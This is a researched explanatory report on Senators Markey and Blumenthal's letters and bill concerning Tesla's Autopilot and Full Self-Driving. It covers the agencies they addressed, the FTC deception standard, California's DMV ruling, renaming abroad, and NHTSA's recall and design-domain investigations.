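# Senators Markey and Blumenthal's campaign over Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

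## The two senators, Tesla's systems and the agencies they wrote to

Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut are Democratic US senators. Since April 2021 they have written letters about the driver-assistance software in cars made by Tesla, the electric-vehicle company that Elon Musk runs. They argue that Tesla's product names and advertising mislead buyers, that the software should work only on the roads it was designed for, and that Tesla has not backed up its safety claims. Most of the letters went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls. One went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive advertising, and one to Musk.

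In May 2018, before their campaign over Tesla, the senators asked major carmakers and technology companies how they kept test drives on public roads safe, according to Senator Markey's office (2022). When they took up Tesla in 2021, both sat on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and they cited their membership in *Blumenthal & Markey Call for FTC Investigation Into Tesla's Misleading Advertising*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. The committee handles bills on highway safety and consumer protection, which covers the work of both agencies. By June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) was describing only Markey as a member.

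### What a senator's letter can do

A senator with a committee seat takes part in hearings and helps draft bills, but the senator's personal letters do not carry the committee's authority. In *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took the view that the power to investigate the government belongs to each chamber of Congress, which can delegate it to committees, subcommittees and their chairs. Any other member may ask an agency for information, but the agency may choose not to answer. The member cannot back the request with a subpoena (a legally binding demand for documents or testimony) or the threat of contempt proceedings. A company may also ignore the letter, since a member acting alone can count only on voluntary cooperation from both officials and private persons.

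These are the executive branch's own lawyers, who have a reason to read Congress's rights narrowly. But Congress's own research service agrees with them on the main point. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), members may investigate on their own initiative but generally lack compulsory powers without the support of their chamber or a committee. The Justice Department softened its tone in 2019, when it advised that agencies may give individual members' requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration", though this still leaves the choice with the agency.

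A statute binds an agency, but two senators cannot pass one by themselves. They have to rely on persuasion, and the legislative attorneys Garvey and Sheffner (2021) write that Congress's non-binding tools depend on it for their effect. Senators have more means of persuasion than ordinary correspondents. They can slow Senate business through extended debate, offer amendments, and vote on the president's nominees to run agencies. They can also release their letter to the press, so that the public can see if the agency doesn't answer.

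Markey and Blumenthal were also, in effect, asking NHTSA to use powers that they did not have themselves. The agency can compel answers from Tesla, and the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported on documents showing that it had subpoenaed the company for information on several crashes. The senators gave NHTSA until 7 July 2026 to answer their questions about Tesla's safety statistics. That deadline had no legal force, but the agency could have legally required Tesla to answer the same questions.

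### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Level 2

The letters concern two products. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic while the driver supervises. It requires both Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, and Autosteer, which manages steering, to be on, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2021), a federal agency that investigates crashes. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a paid system that also handles city streets and turns. Tesla sells it in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

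A commuter driving from a suburb to an office in the city might turn on Autopilot on the highway and set her speed at 65 miles per hour. The car follows the curve of the lane, slows when the truck ahead slows, and speeds up again when the truck pulls away. She still has to watch the road the whole time. If roadworks have removed the lane markings, or a fire engine is stopped in her lane, the car may not respond correctly, and she must be ready to brake or steer at once. At her exit she takes over and drives the city streets herself.

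On the same trip with FSD, the car can take the exit, stop at a red light, turn left across traffic and carry on to the office, perhaps without her touching the wheel or the pedals. But she still has the same duty. If the car begins its left turn while a cyclist is coming the other way, she has to see the cyclist and stop the car.

Engineers therefore put both systems at Level 2 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, which writes technical standards for the car industry. The scale runs from 0 to 5, and NHTSA often uses it. At Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed in some circumstances, while a human must monitor the surroundings at all times and do the rest of the driving, as the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog's *Letter to FTC on Tesla Deceptive Practices* (2019) summarised NHTSA's account. A car that can perform more manoeuvres is still at Level 2 if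 the driver has to keep watching. At Level 3 the driver may look away and do something else, provided they can take over when the car asks. Nevada and California approved a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz in 2023.

Supervising a car that seldom needs help is dull, and people do it badly. *Driver Assistance Technologies* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gathers the evidence, including an insurance-industry survey of 604 regular users of three partial-automation systems. Depending on the system, between 12 percent and half of users said they were comfortable letting it drive without watching the road, even though Level 2 requires drivers to watch it. Self-reported comfort is weaker evidence than a record of what people do at the wheel.

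### Which agency handles what

A driver may trust the car too much because of an advertisement, or because the software did not warn her when her attention drifted. Different federal agencies handle complaints about advertising and complaints about software.

NHTSA sets federal safety standards for vehicles, and carmakers certify for themselves that they meet them. It also investigates possible defects and can require a recall, which obliges the maker to fix a safety defect. Tesla often does this with an over-the-air software update. GAO found that NHTSA oversaw 56 recalls for defects in driver-assistance technology across the industry in 2022. At the time of GAO's audit, there was no federal safety standard for partial automation, so defect investigations were the agency's main way to regulate systems like Autopilot.

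The FTC can investigate and act on a company's claims, omissions or practices if they matter to buyers and are likely to mislead a reasonable buyer. This authority covers the marketing of driver-assistance systems.

An earlier dispute with Tesla shows how responsibility is divided between NHTSA and the FTC. In October 2018 Tesla wrote on its blog that the Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any vehicle NHTSA had ever tested. NHTSA's chief counsel, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to Musk that this claim broke the agency's guidelines on using its crash ratings in advertising. Tesla's lawyer replied that the information was fair and objective. NHTSA could publish guidelines and object, but it told Tesla it would ask the FTC to investigate whether the claim was deceptive, the Los Angeles Times reported. Morrison later became head of NHTSA, and the senators addressed their June 2026 letter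 to him.

Later officials also treated marketing as outside their remit, even when they disliked Tesla's wording. Pete Buttigieg, then head of the Transportation Department, which includes NHTSA, thought the name Autopilot lacked common sense but said marketing language was not part of his department's investigations, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Autopilot Doesn’t Live Up to Its Name, Buttigieg Says* (2023). Markey and Blumenthal nearly conceded the point. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2024), they and four colleagues wrote that carmakers' advertising "may be outside NHTSA's jurisdiction" and asked the agency to coordinate with others.

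So the senators had to divide their requests. They wrote to the FTC in August 2021 about the systems' names and advertising, and to NHTSA about defects, crash data and limits on which roads the systems could be used on.

### The Texas crash and the first letter

The joint campaign on Tesla began with a crash that turned out not to involve Autopilot. On the evening of 17 April 2021, a 2019 Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both men in the car. Rescuers found nobody behind the wheel, and local police said they believed the driver's seat had been empty when the car crashed. Many people took this to mean that the car had been driving itself.

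Within two days, Musk wrote on Twitter that the data recovered so far showed Autopilot was not enabled and that the owner had not bought FSD. He added that standard Autopilot needs lane lines to turn on, and that this street had none. The Hill's *Senate Democrats ask regulator to look into driver-assist systems* (2021) reported his reply alongside the investigators' early belief that no one had been at the wheel.

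Markey and Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA's acting administrator, Steven Cliff, on 22 April, five days after the crash. They sent a copy to the NTSB, an independent board that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order a recall. In the letter, which Senator Blumenthal's office (2021) published, they asked for a complete investigation into the exact cause of the crash and for recommendations on how to improve automated driving and driver assistance. They also raised two older criticisms, that Tesla had misrepresented what its systems could do and that Autopilot might lack safeguards against drivers who stop paying attention. The letter did not prompt the two agencies' investigations, which were already open and which the senators welcomed in their opening lines.

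The NTSB took nearly two years to finish its investigation, but it rejected the empty-seat theory much sooner. In October 2021 it announced in an interim update that both front seats had been occupied at the time of the crash, based on the damaged steering wheel and the car's data recorder (NTSB, 2021). Its final report, released on 8 February 2023, concluded that the driver had most likely been in his seat when the car struck the tree and had moved to the back afterwards. Home security video showed both men getting into the front seats. *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved* (Krisher, 2023) reported that the recorder showed a fastened driver's belt and, in the last five seconds, accelerator movements consistent with a person's foot.

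Shepardson and Jin (2023) reported that the board found no sign in the data that Autopilot had been used at any time while this owner had the car. Autopilot could not have worked on that street anyway, for the reason Musk had given. Cruise control could have, but only up to 30 miles per hour, and the car reached 67. It left the road after traveling about 550 feet from the driver's home. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol together with two sedating antihistamines. His blood alcohol was almost twice the Texas limit.

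This means the crash that prompted the senators' letter is not evidence that Autopilot fails or that it tempts people out of the driver's seat, and Musk's denial held up. The senators had been fairly careful about the crash itself, calling the reports conflicting, citing Musk's denial and asking investigators to find the cause. They were less careful when they counted it as the 28th Tesla crash under investigation by NHTSA and wrote that they feared a "pattern", because an open investigation is not yet a finding and nobody knew what had caused the latest crash.

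The senators' broader worry had stronger support in earlier crashes, and a letter based on those would have held up better than one based on the crash in Spring, Texas. Before 2021, the NTSB had found that drivers' misuse of partial automation played a role in three fatal crashes, all in Teslas running on Autopilot.

### The record from 2021 to 2026

The letter of June 2026 appears to be the senators' latest on the subject as of December 2026. Kirkham (2026) reported in *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data* that they sent it on Monday 15 June, but Markey's office dated it 16 June. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat in the House of Representatives, asked for action on 10 September over videos that appeared to show Tesla drivers asleep, according to Shepardson (2026) in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. The table covers only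 driver assistance, so it omits a letter in which the two senators pressed Musk to recall cars over steering and suspension failures, which Mediaite reported in *Dem Senators Demand Elon Musk Recall Teslas*.

| Date | Form | Addressee | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2021 | Letter | NHTSA, copied to the NTSB | Investigate the Texas crash and recommend improvements |
| 18 August 2021 | Letter | FTC | Investigate the advertising of Autopilot and FSD |
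| 3 February 2022 | Joint statement | Public | NHTSA should keep acting on reported braking flaws |
| 8 February 2022 | Letter | Elon Musk, Tesla | Address safety concerns about Autopilot and FSD |
| 18 April 2024 | Letter, with four other senators | NHTSA | Restrict systems to the conditions they were designed for |
| Soon after 18 April 2024 | Joint statement | Public | None; praised NHTSA's new Autopilot investigation |
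| September 2025 | Letter | NHTSA | Investigate FSD's behaviour at railroad crossings |
| December 2025 | Bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act | Congress | Ban self-driving technology from operating outside its design conditions |
| 15 or 16 June 2026 | Letter | NHTSA | Examine Tesla's FSD safety claims and widen crash reporting |

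## Whether the names and advertising mislead: the request to the FTC

Markey objected to the name Autopilot before he and Blumenthal wrote their first joint letter about Tesla. In September 2019 a video spread online that seemed to show a Tesla owner asleep at the wheel on the Massachusetts Turnpike. A local television station then interviewed another owner, who had woken well past his exit and believed his car had driven for miles on Autopilot while he slept. He showed the reporter how he got around the car's reminders to keep his hands on the wheel. Other drivers did this with a water bottle, a weight or an orange.

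Markey sent Tesla a list of questions that November. NBC10 Boston's *Sen. Markey Calls on Tesla to Rebrand Autopilot Feature* reports that he asked whether the company had exhaustively tested the ways to evade Autopilot's safeguards, whether it tracked the videos that taught people how to do so, and what it would do about the system's "now-known flaws".

Alexandra Veitch, Tesla's senior director of government relations, replied on 20 December. Autopilot checked for a driver by sensing torque, the turning force that a hand puts on the steering wheel. Veitch wrote that in most situations a sleepy driver's limp hand or a drunk driver's coarse grip would no longer pass this check. Tesla conceded that devices sold to trick Autopilot might work for a short time, but generally not for a whole trip, according to BusinessLIVE's *Senator wants ‘misleading’ Tesla Autopilot rebranded*. It blamed the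 videos on "a few bad actors" among its customers. Veitch added that no monitoring technology on the market, including cameras, was immune to misuse, and that drivers' abuse of Autopilot was not a flaw in the product.

After meeting Tesla representatives, Markey recommended in January 2020 that the company rebrand and remarket Autopilot and add a backup system to check that drivers were awake and watching. He called the name "inherently misleading" because, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Should Rebrand ‘Flawed’ Autopilot System, Senator Urges*, it undermines the instruction in Tesla's manuals that drivers stay in control. Tesla didn't have to comply, and it kept the name in the United States for another six years.

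The sleeping drivers were better evidence for the second recommendation than for the first. Someone who wedges an orange into a steering wheel knows that the car requires a hand on it. He may overestimate how well the car drives without him, but that belief could have come from months of uneventful driving as easily as from the word "Autopilot". To show that the name misleads, Markey needed evidence of what buyers thought it meant.

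### The FTC's test for deception

The FTC considers whether a claim is likely to mislead a reasonable buyer and whether it is material, meaning that it matters to the purchase. Eight days after the senators wrote to the agency, William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, applied this test to Tesla in *Machine Driver Vs. Human Driver in Possible FTC Action Against Tesla*, published by JURIST.

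The word "likely" means that the FTC does not have to find a customer whom the advertisement fooled or injured. The agency also considers the net impression an advertisement leaves, so a literally true statement can still be deceptive. Widen's example is a Tesla video whose text says that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons and that the car is driving itself. That may have been true during filming, but the video also implies that the car never needs a driver, which Tesla's manuals contradict.

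An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. For safety claims, that usually means competent and reliable scientific evidence, and the FTC can win by showing that the company had none. Some critics object that this spares the government from proving a claim false, and that the First Amendment protects speech that nobody has shown to be true or false. The objection has some force where the evidence is unsettled, as with Tesla's claim that Autopilot is safer than human drivers. It is much weaker against the name "Full Self-Driving", because Tesla itself had acknowledged that the system was only at Level 2. Roll Call's *Senators urge FTC to investigate Tesla ‘Autopilot’ marketing* reported that one of the company's lawyers did so in a December 2020 letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

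The FTC can forbid a product name, but only when a milder remedy, such as requiring a disclosure, would not remove the deception. Widen cites ABS Tech Sciences, which the FTC barred from using "ABS" in its trade name because buyers would probably confuse its product with factory-fitted anti-lock brakes.

### The letter of August 2021

Markey and Blumenthal wrote to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, on 18 August 2021, two days after NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot crashes. They argued that no fully autonomous car was on sale, that Tesla advertised its cars as if they were fully autonomous, that drivers believed this, and that some of them died as a result.

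The first step was sound, and Tesla's admission to California supported it. For the second, the senators cited a video titled "Full Self-Driving" that Tesla put on YouTube in 2019. It shows a Tesla driving on its own, and by August 2021 it had more than 18 million views. The video is good evidence of what Tesla was telling the public. The number of views indicates how widely the video was watched, but not how many viewers were thinking of buying a car or what they concluded.

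The senators also objected to "repeated overstatements" by Musk. The Reuters reporters Jin and Shepardson noted that he had promised Teslas would soon drive themselves and had missed his own deadlines. A forecast is an awkward basis for a deception case, since saying that a car will drive itself next year implies that it can't yet. But Tesla was charging $10,000 for FSD at the time and had long promised that cars bought with the package would eventually drive without supervision. Buyers who paid for that future ability had a financial reason to care whether the forecasts were honest, so the forecasts could easily be material.

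The senators had a single case to support the claim that drivers believed the advertising. According to the press release from Senator Blumenthal's office, police in California had arrested a man for riding in the back seat of his Tesla on the highway with Autopilot on, and he cited claims about the system by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to justify himself. This is thin evidence, because the man was defending himself after an arrest and nobody can ride in the back without first getting around the car's requirement to keep a hand on the wheel.

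The weakest part of the senators' argument was the link between what drivers believed and the deaths. The senators wrote that at least 11 people had died in crashes with Autopilot active since Tesla introduced it in 2015. That figure doesn't show why the drivers failed to step in. They might have believed an advertisement, grown bored, or come to trust a system that had worked well for months. The survey GAO cited, in which many users of partial automation felt comfortable not watching the road, is consistent with any of these explanations. The products also differed, since the deaths involved Autopilot and the video advertised Full Self-Driving.

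Later events have not settled whether Tesla's marketing misled drivers. In August 2025 a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash, and a federal judge upheld it in February 2026. A jury can hold a carmaker liable for a system's design or warnings without deciding what the driver understood from its marketing, but Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* treats the verdict as proof that Tesla misled drivers.

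None of this would have defeated an FTC case, because the test for deception doesn't require a crash. The deaths were a reason for the agency to treat the complaint as urgent, but the case for deception could rest on the names, the video and the price.

Two consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, had complained to the FTC before the senators did. They asked it to investigate Autopilot's marketing in May 2018, after two fatal crashes, and again in July 2019. In the second letter, they wrote that Tesla was the only carmaker to describe Level 2 cars as "self-driving". They argued that the car's behaviour also deceived people, because it let drivers go for long periods without touching the wheel and could not detect whether they were watching the road. NHTSA's 2018 referral to the FTC is a less exact precedent, because it dealt with Tesla's crash-safety claims for the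 Model 3 and not with the names.

### Whether the warnings cure the names

Tesla's main defence is that it describes the features truthfully. In June 2022 its website stated that the features then available needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The manual says the same, and the car warns drivers who let go of the wheel for too long. It seems unlikely that anyone could use Autopilot for a week and still think it needed no driver.

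California's DMV rejected this defence in its own case, *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022), saying that the disclaimer contradicted the original labels and claims and "does not cure the violation". Some of those claims were on Tesla's website, which described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla told customers that they would only need to get in and name a destination, and that the car would check their calendar if they said nothing. It also said they could get out at the entrance on arrival and leave the car to park itself.

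The best evidence on what buyers believed comes from a survey by a polling expert Tesla hired for the California case. According to Electrek, it found that the names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla's marketing, and "at least partly confused" could cover anything from a vague doubt to a dangerous mistake. But Tesla paid for the survey and had every reason to want a lower number.

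The warnings are a better defence on safety than on money. A dashboard message can stop a driver from looking away, but she sees it only after buying the car, which is too late if the name persuaded her to spend $10,000 on something the car couldn't do. The statement on the website is a stronger defence if she read it before she paid.

### What the FTC did

A spokesman confirmed that the FTC had received the senators' letter and declined to comment further. Blumenthal told Roll Call that the complaint was "exactly in the FTC's wheelhouse" and that he would be surprised and disappointed if the agency did not open an investigation. By then, the FTC had had NHTSA's referral for three years and had taken no public action on it either.

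As of December 2026, there was still no sign of public FTC action against Tesla over the names. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the matter and dropped it. The Justice Department may have gone further. In October 2022, the senators issued a joint statement about its reported investigation into Tesla's advertising, according to Senator Blumenthal's office.

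In a 2025 letter about railroad crossings, the senators asked NHTSA, rather than the FTC, to consider making Tesla adopt a name that did not mislead drivers (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They cited their 2021 letter to the FTC as making a similar suggestion. Seventeen months before the 2025 letter, they had conceded that carmakers' advertising might be outside NHTSA's jurisdiction.

### California forces a change

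Tesla eventually changed the names, and the clearest pressure in the United States came from California's DMV. The DMV licenses car manufacturers and dealers, so it could threaten Tesla's right to build and sell cars in the state. The Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog had asked it to act in May 2018 and again in July 2019, as their *CWD and CAS Tesla Autopilot Letter to DMV 2019* (2019) records. The earliest Tesla advertisement in the DMV's accusation dates from 28 May 2021, almost three months before the senators wrote to the FTC.

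The DMV filed that accusation in July 2022 under the state's existing rules against untrue or misleading advertising. That year California also passed a law, in effect since January 2023, that forbids carmakers and dealers to name or market a partial-automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous.

Tesla tried to have the DMV's case thrown out, but an administrative judge refused in June 2024, less than a month after a federal judge let a proposed class action by Tesla customers go ahead on similar claims. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) pointed out that neither judge had yet ruled on whether the claims were true. The DMV case went to a five-day hearing in July 2025, and the judge issued a proposed decision on 20 November.

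The judge found that "Autopilot" was not plainly false, but that Tesla was using its ambiguity to mislead, and that a reasonable person could believe a car on Autopilot doesn't need constant attention. She called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", Electrek reported. Tesla had argued that no reasonable consumer would be misled, and it also protested that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". According to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy, the judge answered that the DMV may act to prevent deceptive advertising without proof that anyone was deceived or hurt. California's rule resembles the FTC's in this respect.

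The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department adopted her findings on 16 December but softened the penalty. It permanently set aside the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. On 17 February the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would avoid suspension.

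Tesla kept the name the judge had criticized more harshly, "Full Self-Driving", because the DMV accepted the added word "(Supervised)" as sufficient clarification. This resembles the milder remedy Widen described, a disclosure instead of a ban. But it is hard to reconcile with the DMV's position in 2022 that a disclaimer does not cure a label it contradicts. The best defence of the compromise is that buyers are less likely to miss a word in the product's name than a line of small print.

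The senators' September 2025 letter misdates the "(Supervised)" label. It says Tesla adopted the label following an investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2024, but Tesla had introduced it about half a year earlier, in spring 2024. The DMV's account fits the dates better, placing the change after November 2023, when the DMV filed its later accusations against Tesla. The order of events alone does not prove that the case caused the change.

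In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla asked a Los Angeles County court to vacate the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The company argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars needed a driver, and that the department had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016. How long the DMV had known about the names has no bearing on whether they are accurate, though it may be a fair complaint about a slow regulator.

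Markey asked in 2020 for Autopilot to be given a name that implied less capability. In April 2026, a software update instead replaced "Autopilot" in the car's menus with "Self-Driving", according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*.

### New names in China and Europe

Tesla has chosen more modest names in China. It first sold Full Self-Driving there under a Chinese name meaning "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving", then dropped "FSD", and by May 2026 had settled on "Tesla Assisted Driving". Electrek (2026) attributed the changes to a wish to avoid trouble with Chinese regulators.

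On 8 October 2026, Tesla also changed the name in Europe, replacing "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" with "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its websites there. Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, had called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“* (Schock, 2026). *Teslas Fahrassistent* (Hesse, 2026) reported that Musk had spoken with Bilger on 9 September, and that the conversation became public only when the ministry answered a parliamentary question. Bilger then announced that, after a "constructive agreement" with Tesla, he would support approval of the system across Europe. Among other terms, the agreement capped how far the car may exceed the speed limit and made the driver fully responsible. The ministry said that Tesla itself had offered the new name, according to *„Assisted Driving“*, a news-agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

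Tesla may well have volunteered the name, but it had a strong reason to. It wanted approval across Europe, and only some countries, not including Germany, had granted it. American regulators have no similar chance to bargain, because carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles and can sell a Level 2 system without prior approval.

Little evidence connects any of these changes to the senators. The DMV did not mention the senators in its 2022 accusation or in either of its announcements, and the German ministry presented the new name as part of its own dealings with Tesla. Markey had called for a new name years before any of these regulators obtained one. Tesla still sells the system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, the only market where he and Blumenthal have any say.

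## Whether the systems should work only on the roads they were designed for

The senators also want the software to work only on the roads and in the weather its maker designed it for, which renaming the product would not achieve.

### The operational design domain

Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain. The bill Markey and Blumenthal introduced in December 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Stay in Your Lane Act* (2025), defines this domain as the operating conditions, set by the manufacturer, under which a system "is specifically designed to function safely". These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic, road users or road features.

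According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, is "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways" unless it is running with FSD's city-streets feature. Cars join and leave these highways by ramps, so no traffic crosses them.

Suppose the commuter from the first section turns on Autopilot on a divided road through farmland instead. The lane markings are clear, so Autosteer engages. But the road has side roads, and a truck pulls out of one and crosses in front of her. A system built for highways with ramps would rarely face crossing traffic there, and it may not brake. She can brake herself if she is watching, but after months of easy driving she may be used to looking elsewhere and not look up in time. In 2016 and again in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died.

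A manual can tell drivers not to use Autosteer on roads it wasn't designed for, but this works only if they read the warning and obey it. Geofencing software can keep the feature off by comparing the car's position with a map of approved roads and refusing to engage the system anywhere else. General Motors' Super Cruise works only on roads the company has mapped, and Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on highways Ford has approved.

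Geofencing doesn't keep drivers attentive on the approved roads, and NHTSA has investigated BlueCruise as well as Autopilot after fatal crashes (Kidd, 2024, *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do*). A map also doesn't show where there is fog, so a car can stay within a domain that excludes fog only if it can detect it.

### The Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

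NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021 and announced it three days later. The investigation began with eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage in which it tested cars and compared Autopilot with other makers' systems.

NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the end of its investigation, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It excluded 489 of them because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver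 accidentally switched off Autosteer. Foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

NHTSA attributed this to weak checks on drivers' attention in a system that made them confident because it was easy to turn on and did a lot of the driving. The agency called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The finding is mainly about attention, but it also concerns the operating domain, because some of the cars that slid off slippery roads were on Autopilot in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations.

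NHTSA and Tesla discussed these conclusions from October to early December 2023. Tesla then agreed to recall 2,031,220 cars, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", and began sending out a software update.

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency matched each part of the update to a problem:

| Problem | What the update did |
|---|---|
| Drivers unsure whether Autosteer is still on | Added an optional setting in which one pull of the stalk starts Autopilot, and overriding the steering by accident turns off steering and cruise control together |
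| Autopilot can be engaged off the highway | Made the attention checks stricter near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention right after turning it on | Increased monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers may stop supervising | Suspended Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts too small and too low | Enlarged the text and, on the Model 3 and Model Y, moved it higher |

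NHTSA treated off-highway use as a problem, but the update did not prevent it. On the farmland road, the stop sign faces the truck driver and the commuter has no traffic control ahead of her, so the stricter checks might never start. (Tesla described the checks a little more broadly, as applying outside controlled-access highways as well as near traffic controls.) Either way, the car has to detect that it is off the highway before it can apply a stricter rule there. Tesla could probably have used the same information to keep Autosteer off.

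By January 2026, Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 cars, about 99 percent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

Markey and Blumenthal called the recall "critically needed" but "egregiously overdue" in a joint statement the day after Tesla filed it (Office of Senator Markey, 2023). They urged NHTSA to keep investigating and Tesla to stop misleading drivers. They did not yet complain that Autopilot would still work on roads other than highways.

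### The letter of April 2024

Four months later, on 18 April 2024, they and Senators Peter Welch, Elizabeth Warren, Ben Ray Luján and Bernie Sanders made that complaint in a letter to Sophie Shulman, NHTSA's acting head (Office of Senator Markey, 2024). The senators welcomed the Autopilot investigation but objected that NHTSA had "stopped short" of making Tesla, or carmakers in general, disable Level 2 features outside the conditions they were built for. They asked the agency to pair recalls with new rules that would confine the systems to those conditions.

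The case for a rule is that a recall covers only one company's cars and usually comes after people have been hurt. The senators noted that more than half of the 2023 models sold in the United States had Level 2 systems, and that in many cars nothing stopped drivers from using them on roads they weren't designed for. They added that some of these systems already had geofencing.

The senators cited the NTSB's long-standing recommendation that NHTSA restrict driving systems to the conditions in which they are safe. In 2016, David Kidd, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a safety group funded by insurers, had urged NHTSA to do this. Kidd writes that the NTSB made the same recommendation later, after investigating several fatal crashes of Teslas on Autopilot. He welcomed the senators' letter for having "added weight" to an old demand, which seems a fair description.

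The senators also wanted fuller data on Level 2 crashes, if carmakers could supply it without invading drivers' privacy. Apart from the passage on marketing, much of the rest concerned driverless cars. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian twenty feet in October 2023, they wanted NHTSA to be wary of exempting more vehicles from the usual safety standards.

The request for data matters to the argument about domains because nobody outside the companies and NHTSA can say how many crashes a geofence would have prevented. The senators gave no figure for how many crashes had happened outside a system's domain, and NHTSA gave none when it summed up its Autopilot investigation. Kidd found that companies had blacked out, as confidential, more than 80 percent of the narratives in public crash reports for partially automated vehicles. In nearly a quarter of the crashes of highly automated vehicles,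 companies had also withheld whether the vehicle was inside its domain.

### Whether the recall was adequate

On 25 April 2024, a week after the letter, NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. It announced this the next day. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the inquiry covers the use of Autopilot in "environments the system is not designed for".

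NHTSA had several reasons to doubt the recall update. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and they fell into the same three groups as before. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Owners had to turn on the one-pull setting themselves, and could turn it off while driving. Tesla had also released other updates, including one to reduce hydroplaning crashes, and the agency wanted to know why they had not been part of the recall.

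Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the update failed, since there might have been more without it. In May NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison. It also asked how stricter checks near traffic controls were supposed to remedy off-highway use. The test results and the optional setting are better evidence than the crash count that the update was a weak remedy, because neither depends on how far people drove.

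The senators' letter probably did not prompt the inquiry, despite the timing. NHTSA gave the recall itself as the reason, and it is hard to believe that the agency analysed the crashes and tested the cars within a week. The inquiry appears to be still open as of December 2026. NHTSA has not imposed the rule the senators asked for.

### Full Self-Driving in fog and at railroad crossings

A highway-only geofence makes little sense for FSD, which Tesla sells for use on city streets. Limits on its use have to depend on conditions other than road type, such as visibility.

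NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in poor visibility on 17 October 2024. By the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. Shepardson reports that the investigation covers 3.2 million cars. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether FSD can detect when its view is impaired and warn the driver in time to respond. Tesla had changed the software to address this, but the change might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. If FSD can't detect when conditions are too poor for it, it can't reliably limit itself to the conditions it was designed for, even if rules require it to.

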